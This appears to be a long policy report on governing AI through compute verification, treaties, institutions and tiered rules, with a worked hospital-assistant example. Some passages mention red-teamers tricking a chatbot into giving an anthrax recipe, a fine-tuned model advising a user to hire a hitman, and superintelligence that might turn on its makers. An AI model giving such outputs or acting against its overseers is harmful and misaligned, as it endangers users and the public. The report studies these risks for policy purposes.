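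Another method is to repeat some of the work. The data centre declares every job, and devices on its network cables record traces of the data going in and out. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of jobs and compare the results. If a cheat has falsified a share *p* of the jobs and the inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of jobs are falsified, the chance that 300 randomly chosen reruns include none of them is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A modest sample can therefore catch even a small fraud, if the records are complete and the chips are in a known data centre.

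Verification equipment is at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware firm, describes its pilot of a verification system on a single rack of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a design that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests verification may be workable but identifies two persistent difficulties: inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see military or commercial secrets, and a country cannot easily prove that it has no hidden project.

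### What American chip controls show

The United States already controls AI hardware, but it does so to constrain China, not under an international agreement. Chinese developers had avoided its chip export limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

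The rule seems likely to hurt Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If they are right, restricting chips is effective even against a developer that uses them efficiently.

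The loophole also shows why a treaty could not rely on export records. A chip in Malaysia with valid export paperwork can be used to train a model for a company in Beijing, so inspectors would need to know who was using the chip and for what.

Export controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and Scher and colleagues note that it already makes some notable ones. The more it succeeds, the harder it will be to monitor the world's supply through a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but China will have less reason to accept once it no longer needs American chips.

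### An atomic agency, a CERN or something else

Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. It uses inspectors, more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. Countries that accept its checks can get civilian nuclear technology, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

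Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies this bargain to chips. He proposes four institutions:

- **National regulation:** developers assess the risks of their largest training runs beforehand, and governments audit data centres and eventually approve releases.
- **An International AI Agency:** it harmonises and monitors these national systems, and helps to share the benefits of AI.
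- **A Secure Chips Agreement:** only countries that meet the agency's standards may import the best chips. It is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
- **A public-private partnership:** the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together.

AI suits this model better than nuclear technology does in one respect, because fewer companies make the relevant goods. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

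The nuclear analogy is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and the amount needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, but the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes would make much less sense if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training over many small sites. His proposed chip agreement also offers little to a country that can make its own chips.

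The nuclear record is mixed as well. The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of an agreement to prevent it.

Kokotajlo points to a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that favours an AI deal. A government's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks superintelligent AI probably would under current conditions. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe this, each would have a selfish reason to stop developing it, which they never had with nuclear weapons.

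Others propose that countries build advanced AI together, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. The comparison holds on cost, since leading training runs are extremely expensive. A single project would also have no competitors to race against.

A joint AI laboratory would differ from CERN, which does no military work, publishes its results, and has physicists who do not mind if another country builds an accelerator. The laboratory would produce something of huge commercial and military value, and would reduce risk only if governments also stopped everyone else from building it, so it would still need an inspectorate. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes combining the laboratory and inspectorate in an international body that would hold most frontier computing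 in a few secure facilities, while states kept the means to shut it down.

China would be outside Belfield's partnership, and agreements with adversaries would come only in its last phase, so it is less like CERN than it first appears. China might reasonably see it as an American project to win the race.

An inspectorate is a better first step than a joint laboratory, because rivals can check each other without sharing their best technology. A joint laboratory makes more sense later. MIRI's conditions for ending the halt it proposes may include a single, globally monitored project.

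### What the United Nations has done

Existing international bodies have none of these powers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise evidence but do not prescribe policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and others, and scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect data centres or give orders to companies.

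*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 when leaders met in New York and discussed AI at length. That Monday, after the attack on Hugging Face, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.

On Tuesday the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on Wednesday and asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

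Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls. He welcomed the speeches but wanted licensing and liability laws. Twenty-two countries are a respectable start, but no treaty on superintelligence can work without the United States, whose president had just ruled one out.

Common testing standards are a more realistic first step. They would not limit anyone, but inspectors would need them later. MIRI also expects its agreement to grow in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

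### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have some experience of trying to write an AI treaty. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, under a UN convention on inhumane weapons that has 128 parties. Decisions there need consensus, so a single party can block them. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opponents.

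Supporters of a treaty hoped for progress at the convention's review conference in November 2026. At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding agreement at the conference, according to Aguirre's institute, which co-sponsored the forum. This was twelve years after the first meeting, and in that time AI had advanced from labelling photographs to proving famous conjectures.

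In 1995, members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But those lasers were a specific device of limited military value, whereas autonomy is useful to almost every army, comes in degrees and depends on software. An inspector looking at a drone may therefore not be able to tell whether a person has to approve each strike.

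Like drones, superintelligence appeals to militaries and is vaguely defined. But a cap on training would be easier to verify than limits on drone software, because large data centres are hard to hide. A superintelligence treaty would also need fewer countries at the start. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, so the treaty's supporters should probably avoid any forum where 128 governments each have a veto.

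### Secret projects

Critics doubt that inspectors would find every chip, and even Plan A estimates that they would miss about 1.5% of existing ones. If a government hid 500,000 H100s and ran them together at the speed assumed above, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in under three days. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the total.

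The AI Futures Project replies that one large training run does not produce superintelligence. Developers need years of experiments, and a secret project with few chips would fall steadily behind the open ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A does not aim for a much longer delay. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about this estimate and remain substantially uncertain.

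Whistleblowers may be a better safeguard than the calculation, because a project with half a million chips would need builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could report it. This makes the promise of asylum in MIRI's draft more important than it looks.

### Better algorithms

A limit on data centres would fail if somebody discovered how to train superintelligence on a few ordinary computers. In the online debate after Plan A was announced, which the AI Futures Project recorded, one critic wanted to stop researchers from publishing any new methods. The critic argued that open research would give everyone any breakthrough, including secret projects.

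Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm. Both could use it secretly, so the deal would survive only if each feared the result enough not to use it.

Neither design handles a sudden breakthrough well, but the choice between them is clearer for ordinary, gradual progress. Publishing everything weakens the limits on hardware a little each year, which would be too much for an agreement meant to last for decades. If the agreement lasts only a decade, openness may be worth that loss. A commenter in the same debate suggested, as a compromise, tightly restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms advance, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

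### Concentrated power

An agency that tracks chips and interviews scientists could become oppressive, particularly if authoritarian governments help to run it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

This is a fair reply about companies, but it does not justify the treaty's structure. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and every other member would have to accept the changes. Plan A spreads power more widely by creating no global regulator and letting other countries' companies catch up, but Astral Codex Ten still describes those countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Either deal would be easier to defend if a few other governments had real votes, although each extra vote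 would slow decisions.

### Lost benefits

Delaying advanced AI would lead to more deaths if it could cure diseases sooner. Astral Codex Ten points out that delay might also leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI could help prevent, such as pandemics.

MIRI's draft agreement would let existing models keep running and allow specialised ones for uses such as drug discovery. This would preserve much of AI's benefit, since 2026 models can already do original mathematics and businesses have barely begun to use them. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI were frozen at its current level, it would transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

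Plan A would give up much less. It forecasts that the economy will grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s and that only 8% of Americans will have paid work by 2037. Anyone who finds these extraordinary forecasts absurd should also doubt the group's view that superintelligence is only a few years away. If the forecasts are roughly right, people now in middle age would still live to see most of the benefits after a decade's delay. People too ill to wait would lose the most, and neither plan offers them much beyond the medical research that today's AI can do.

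## Instruments and institutions compared across the three tiers

A reviewer at the FDA reads studies of one product, while an inspector under a treaty on superintelligence would count chips. Both need to know which systems the rule covers, what evidence to ask for and what to do if the evidence is poor. The table compares the eight cases on those points, using one law or proposal where a case involves several.

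| Case | Trigger | What someone must show | Who checks | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software: FDA rules | A stated medical use | Safety and effectiveness for that use, or equivalence to an older device | The FDA | No sale, or a recall |
| Hiring software: New York's audit law | Heavy reliance on a score in hiring | Selection rates by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires | Fines for a missing audit or notice, but not for a bad result |
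| Biological design models: US policy on DNA orders | A DNA order by a federally funded researcher | That the supplier screens orders and customers | NIST | Loss of funding |
| General-purpose models: the EU's upper level | 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, or a decision by the Commission | An assessment of systemic risks and steps to reduce them | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or a recall |
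| Frontier developers: California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | A published safety framework that the company follows | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Model releases: the US letter of June 2026 | Officials' concern about hacking | No published standard | The Commerce Department | A licence requirement that took two models off the market |
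| AGI as a trigger: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Any of six warning signs | That the system has none of them | A new department and the courts | Up to 20 years in prison |
| International limits: MIRI's draft treaty | 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or more than 16 H100 chips | Approved training code and declared chips | American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, then force |

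The harshest penalties apply where the evidence is among the weakest. New York's audit law has no fine for a bad result, while under the Ban Act an engineer could go to prison over a loosely defined trait. Lawmakers set harsher penalties where they fear much greater harm, but a regulator's mistakes would then do the most damage in the cases where mistakes are most likely.

### Four conditions that explain the pattern

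A regulator can approve a product before sale only if someone can test the job it does. Insulin dosing has right answers, so the FDA can require a minimum score. A general-purpose model has no single job, but an auditor can still check whether its developer follows a sensible process, and a tester can measure one ability at a time, such as hacking. Process audits are weaker evidence of safety because a company can follow a thorough process and still build something dangerous.

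Holding makers liable works best when they can foresee how customers will use the product, and developers of general-purpose models often cannot. In those cases, lawmakers can put the main duty on whoever chooses the use and require the developer to give that party the information it needs. Lawmakers can also make developers pay even for harms that were unforeseeable, as American law often does for people who use explosives. This removes the argument about foresight, but it makes developers pay for some of their customers' bad decisions.

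Whether regulators should act before or after a harm depends largely on whether it can be undone. The FDA cannot reverse a death caused by a faulty device, but it can recall the device before many more patients die. No regulator can recall a pandemic once it has spread. Liability also deters very large harms poorly, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million, a two-hundredth as much. The company therefore has far too little reason to be careful, so the rules have to take effect before the harm, through licences, containment or checks on DNA orders.

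If a system does not exist yet, governments can still control chips, ask developers about their plans, prepare emergency powers and negotiate with one another. They can also ban it, but the ban's drafters must describe something they have never seen, which helps explain the Ban Act's very broad list of warning signs.

| | Can anyone test the task? | Can the maker foresee the use? | Can anyone undo or contain the harm? | Does the system exist? |
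|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
| Hiring software | Partly | Yes | Mostly, with compensation | Yes |
| Biological design models | Partly | No | Not in the worst case | Yes |
| General-purpose models | One ability at a time | No | Depends on the use | Yes |
| AGI | No accepted test | No | Perhaps not | Disputed |

Biological design models are narrow, but their row looks more like the row for general-purpose models than the row for hiring software. A government that chose its instruments by tier alone would audit a virus design tool for fairness, as it would hiring software. The four conditions are a better guide, although applying them takes more judgement than applying a compute threshold.

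### Staff, budgets and powers

Four kinds of institution could do the checking, and they differ enormously in size.

| Type | Example | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | FDA | About 19,000 before the government cut some 3,500 jobs in 2025 | About $7 billion a year |
| Central technical office | EU AI Office | 145 in July 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Central technical office | Britain's AI Security Institute | About 100 | £360 million, spread over several years |
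| Security agency | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | About 3,300 before cuts of a third | About $3 billion in 2025 |
| International body | IAEA | About 2,500 | €442 million regular budget for 2026 |

Most people at the FDA and CISA do not work on AI, so the figures overstate what those agencies can devote to it. The NSA keeps its budget secret.

For most narrow systems, a regulator needs expertise in the field more than expertise in AI. A radiologist can judge whether a missed tumour matters without knowing how to train a neural network, and an employment lawyer can interpret a selection rate. The regulator also needs the power to demand records and stop a sale. Its independence from the companies it regulates is harder to guarantee. Industry fees fund nearly half of the FDA's budget, which gives companies as a group some influence over its priorities, though no single company can withdraw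 the money.

Governing general-purpose models requires people who can attack them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff at the AI Security Institute tricking a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax. The staff also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model in about six hours. Such people are expensive. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and most can earn no more than £145,000 a year at the institute. One of its founders, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

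Companies do not tell researchers at the British institute how they train their best models, and the institute cannot require them to. The AI Office can demand that information but has few people to examine it. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández says that most staff in the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

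CAISI, the American testing centre, is short of money. IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and estimates that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment in July to give it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Its independence is also in doubt. In June, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Some findings should stay secret, but CAISI's tests are of little use to Congress or the public if the government can stop it from publishing the results.

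Security agencies are better suited to assessing hacking and weapons risks, because the details of a test can help an attacker. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation, single out cybersecurity and nuclear technology as areas where governments already have the expertise to assess models. Secrecy makes security agencies hard to check, so an outside body with security clearance should review their thresholds and decisions. They would be a poor choice for assessing hiring software, because applicants need to see the evidence.

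Rules for AGI would need inspectors who understand chips and AI research and have the power to enter a company or data centre before anyone releases a product. If the rules were international, the inspectors would also need to be independent of the countries they inspected. The usual model is the IAEA, which is fairly cheap. Its 2026 budget includes €171.4 million for nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025), and it serves 180 member states (Di Sario, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, 2026).

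But the IAEA depends on its members for money. In June 2026 its head warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid their contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). An AI inspectorate with similar funding could run short of money when a large member disliked its findings. A levy on AI chips would probably provide steadier funding.

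National leaders have asked for something more modest than MIRI's inspectorate. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders, urges UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No American, Chinese or British leader signed. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others already develop shared testing methods through a network, Christoph notes, and that network could supply the standards. A meeting of governments would be much weaker than an inspection, but it would at least settle in advance which governments contact each other after an alarming test.

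### A hospital assistant under all the rules

A hypothetical company, Fennel, uses another company's frontier model to build an assistant for hospitals. The assistant writes up consultations, sorts emergency patients by urgency and suggests diagnoses to doctors. A hospital in New York and a public hospital in Lyon buy it.

In the United States, each function has its own legal status. Fennel does not need FDA authorisation to write up notes, because that is administration, but it does need it to sort emergency patients, which is a medical use. Suggesting diagnoses may also need authorisation, though American law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can review the basis of the advice themselves. In the EU, emergency triage is on the AI Act's high-risk list and triage software is probably also a medical device, so two start dates eight months apart could apply to the same function.

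| Who | Duty | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Explain what the model can and cannot do | Fennel | In force in the EU |
| Model developer | Assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | AI Office | In force in the EU |
| Model developer | Publish and follow a safety framework | The public and California | In force |
| Model developer | Submit the model for a hacking test | US government | Voluntary |
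| Fennel | Show that the medical functions are safe, and report serious problems | FDA; assessors and national authorities in the EU | In force |
| Fennel | Make clear that users are dealing with AI | Staff and patients | In force in the EU since August 2026 |
| Fennel | Manage risks and design for human oversight | French authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Hospital | Report deaths that the device may have caused | FDA and Fennel | In force in the US |
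| Hospital | Oversee the assistant and keep its logs | French authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Hospital | Assess the effect of triage on fundamental rights before using it | French authorities | December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI. The last duty in the table applies only to certain deployers of systems on the high-risk list. The Lyon hospital would therefore have to carry out an assessment for triage, but not for a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

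Fennel will probably want to fine-tune the model on medical text. If the model has 1 trillion active parameters and Fennel uses 2 billion tokens, the formula 6ND gives

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

That is a ten-thousandth of the compute behind the larger model in the earlier example, far below the one-third at which the EU would treat Fennel as a model provider. But the share of compute is a poor guide to whether Fennel has made the model less safe, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it then advised a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman.

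Suppose the developer updates the model, and the assistant then tells a nurse in New York that a man with chest pain can wait, and he dies. The hospital must report the death to the FDA and Fennel, and Fennel must send its own report. California's law does not count one death from bad advice as a critical safety incident, so the developer, which introduced the fault, may not owe a report to anyone in the United States. If this happened in Lyon, several European authorities could receive separate reports, and each might see only part of the cause.

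Everyone could miss a rarer error. Suppose 400 hospitals each use the assistant for 100 emergency patients a day, and the update adds one dangerous mistake per 20,000 patients. The hospitals would see two such mistakes a day in total, but each hospital would see one only about every 200 days and would probably blame bad luck. Only Fennel or the developer could spot the pattern, and only if somebody collected outcomes from all the hospitals.

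The worst gap is that a security order could shut off a medical device while medical rules prevented its replacement. If officials forced the developer to switch off its model, as happened with Fable in June, the hospitals would lose the assistant immediately. Fennel might have another company's model ready, but the FDA's authorisation rests on tests of the original product, so Fennel would probably need a new submission unless its change control plan covered the swap. None of the rules in the table gives the hospitals a right to any warning. Regulators could fix much of this by requiring developers to notify medical customers of updates and keep old versions running for a time, and by requiring emergency orders to include a plan for hospitals.

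Staff could trigger other rules by asking the assistant to do something else. If the New York hospital relied on it to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the assistant would need an independent bias audit, and Fennel's medical evidence would be useless for that. If a researcher asked it for help with a protein, the main check would come when she ordered the DNA. Under the Ban Act, the hospital might be committing a crime merely by using the assistant if the underlying model could hack.

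Overlap of this kind already affects ChatGPT, which the Commission also regulates as a very large search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface finds that neither set of rules can replace the other, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Böswald recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Hospitals would benefit from a similar link between the AI Office and medical regulators.

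### Aguirre's five risk tiers

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes grading each system by autonomy, generality and intelligence together, rather than sorting systems into narrow, general-purpose and AGI. He treats AGI as the combination of all three traits. His Future of Life Institute (2025) likens the tiers to the five classes in American drug law.

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. A "safety case" in the table is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

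| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
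| RT-4 | Above 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> per second in use | Banned | Banned |

The speed limit in the top tier is unusual because most laws ignore the computing used to run a model. If an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, as assumed for MIRI's limit, the speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of these chips running one AI. Aguirre also counts a large model's training compute towards any smaller model that learns from its outputs. A small model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations on the outputs of one that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would count as slightly above 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This closes a loophole in existing thresholds, but it would also assign a very high compute total to a harmless program that a hospital trained on a chatbot's summaries.

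The scheme's main weakness is its handling of biological design models. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, which puts it in RT-1. A model that designed dangerous viruses would sit in the same tier, and its developer would have no duties before training. Regulators could still demand a safety case before release because of the risk, but the model's tier would give them no reason to examine it. Aguirre's liability rules make this worse, because he would hold makers of advanced AI strictly liable, even if they were not careless, but exempts narrow systems. The scheme does better when an AI agent operates the biological tool, since the combination could be highly intelligent, general and autonomous, and land in RT-3.

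The hospital assistant has the opposite problem. It would count as autonomous even if Fennel required a nurse to confirm every action, as long as a programmer could easily remove that step. An assistant built on a model like GPT-6 Astra would probably be in RT-3 even if the hospital used it only to book appointments. A simple program that sorted emergency patients badly could be in RT-0 and be subject to no duties under the scheme.

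Aguirre's tiers are therefore more useful for deciding how closely to watch a developer than for deciding whether a product is fit for a job. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) does, however, separate developments that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. A prohibition needs a clear definition, practical verification and usually an international agreement. Managing powerful systems involves many grey areas and needs strong institutions. Adding dangerous subjects such as virology as a separate trigger would fix most of the problem in the biological case.

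### Hadfield's registry and regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks lawmakers spend too much time on what the rules should require and too little on the institutions and processes for making them. One of her proposals is a national register of frontier models. Before offering a model in a country, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data it had used, what tests it had run and what risks it knew about, but the model would not have to meet any standard to be registered.

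Commercial buyers would have to help enforce the scheme by checking that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new recruit may legally work in the country. A developer would struggle to sell an unregistered model, even from abroad. The government could also suspend a registration, and buyers would then have to stop using the model. This would be as abrupt for Fennel's hospitals as any other shutdown, but if buyers' checks left a record, officials would know whom to warn.

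Toner and Fist also favour a register, partly because governments could set one up before anyone agrees on how to test models. Their register would include planned and finished systems, so the government would know about models still in testing, like those behind the Hugging Face attack. They leave open how to handle narrow models such as AlphaFold, and a register of frontier models would miss most biological design tools. They also warn that a compute threshold would encourage evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid being reported.

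Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents. If Fennel's assistant ordered medicine by itself, the supplier would need to know whether Fennel or the hospital had to pay. A registered agent would carry the name of someone the supplier could sue. This would help with ordinary business more than with rogue agents, which are unlikely to identify themselves before breaking into a computer.

Her most ambitious idea, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a market for regulation. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of bias in hiring or no added risk of biological weapons. It would license private regulators, who would compete to write and enforce the detailed rules. Each AI company would have to choose a licensed regulator. The government would supervise these regulators and revoke the licence of any whose customers missed the target. Unlike the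 verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, these regulators would write rules as well as check compliance.

Such a market could span the tiers, with different specialists for hiring software and frontier models. It would also bring private money and talent into a field where public offices are short of both. Companies might pick the most lenient regulator, but Hadfield points out that a regulator loses its whole business if the government finds that it has failed.

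That answer is fairly convincing for hiring software, because officials can measure selection rates every year, but much less so for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's customers have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a lenient one's have a 1% chance. After five years, the chance of a clean record is 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or 99.5%, for the strict regulator and 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95%, for the lenient one. The government would most likely see two perfect records, and companies would see that one regulator was cheaper. For severe risks, officials would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

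### China and South Korea

The cases so far come mostly from the United States and Europe, so the Chinese and South Korean rules are a useful check on the four conditions.

China first regulated one type of narrow system, recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must also let users turn off personalised recommendations. Filing suits these algorithms better than approval based on accuracy, because there is no right answer to which video someone should see next.

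In August 2023 China added rules for generative AI services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the same regulator. Hadfield mentions a 2024 draft standard under which a model must answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". The version a Chinese standards committee issued that year requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

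This looks like approval before release for a general-purpose model, which the first condition suggests should not work. China manages it by testing only a small part of what the model does, chiefly whether it produces content the government forbids. The same method could serve better purposes, such as checking how a chatbot responds to chest pain. But a model could pass every such test and still be very good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so the rules would not have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

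The conditions explain China's choice of instruments better than its choice of institution. One regulator leads on both video recommendations and chatbots, although regulating them requires different technical skills, because the government's main concern with both is control of information.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. It sets duties for "high-impact" uses, including health care, hiring and loans, and separate safety duties for developers of advanced models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Ministry of Science and ICT leads on both. The first set of duties could apply to Fennel's assistant and the second to its underlying model. The Korean law handles overlap more neatly than Europe's, because a company that has taken equivalent measures under another law, such as one on medical devices, counts as having complied.

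The Korean law's penalties do not fit the pattern in the table of cases. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A small clinic software company might take that amount seriously, but it is negligible for a frontier developer. Korean officials wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry, and the low fine probably achieves that, but it also means the safety duties for the most powerful models depend mainly on developers' willingness to comply.
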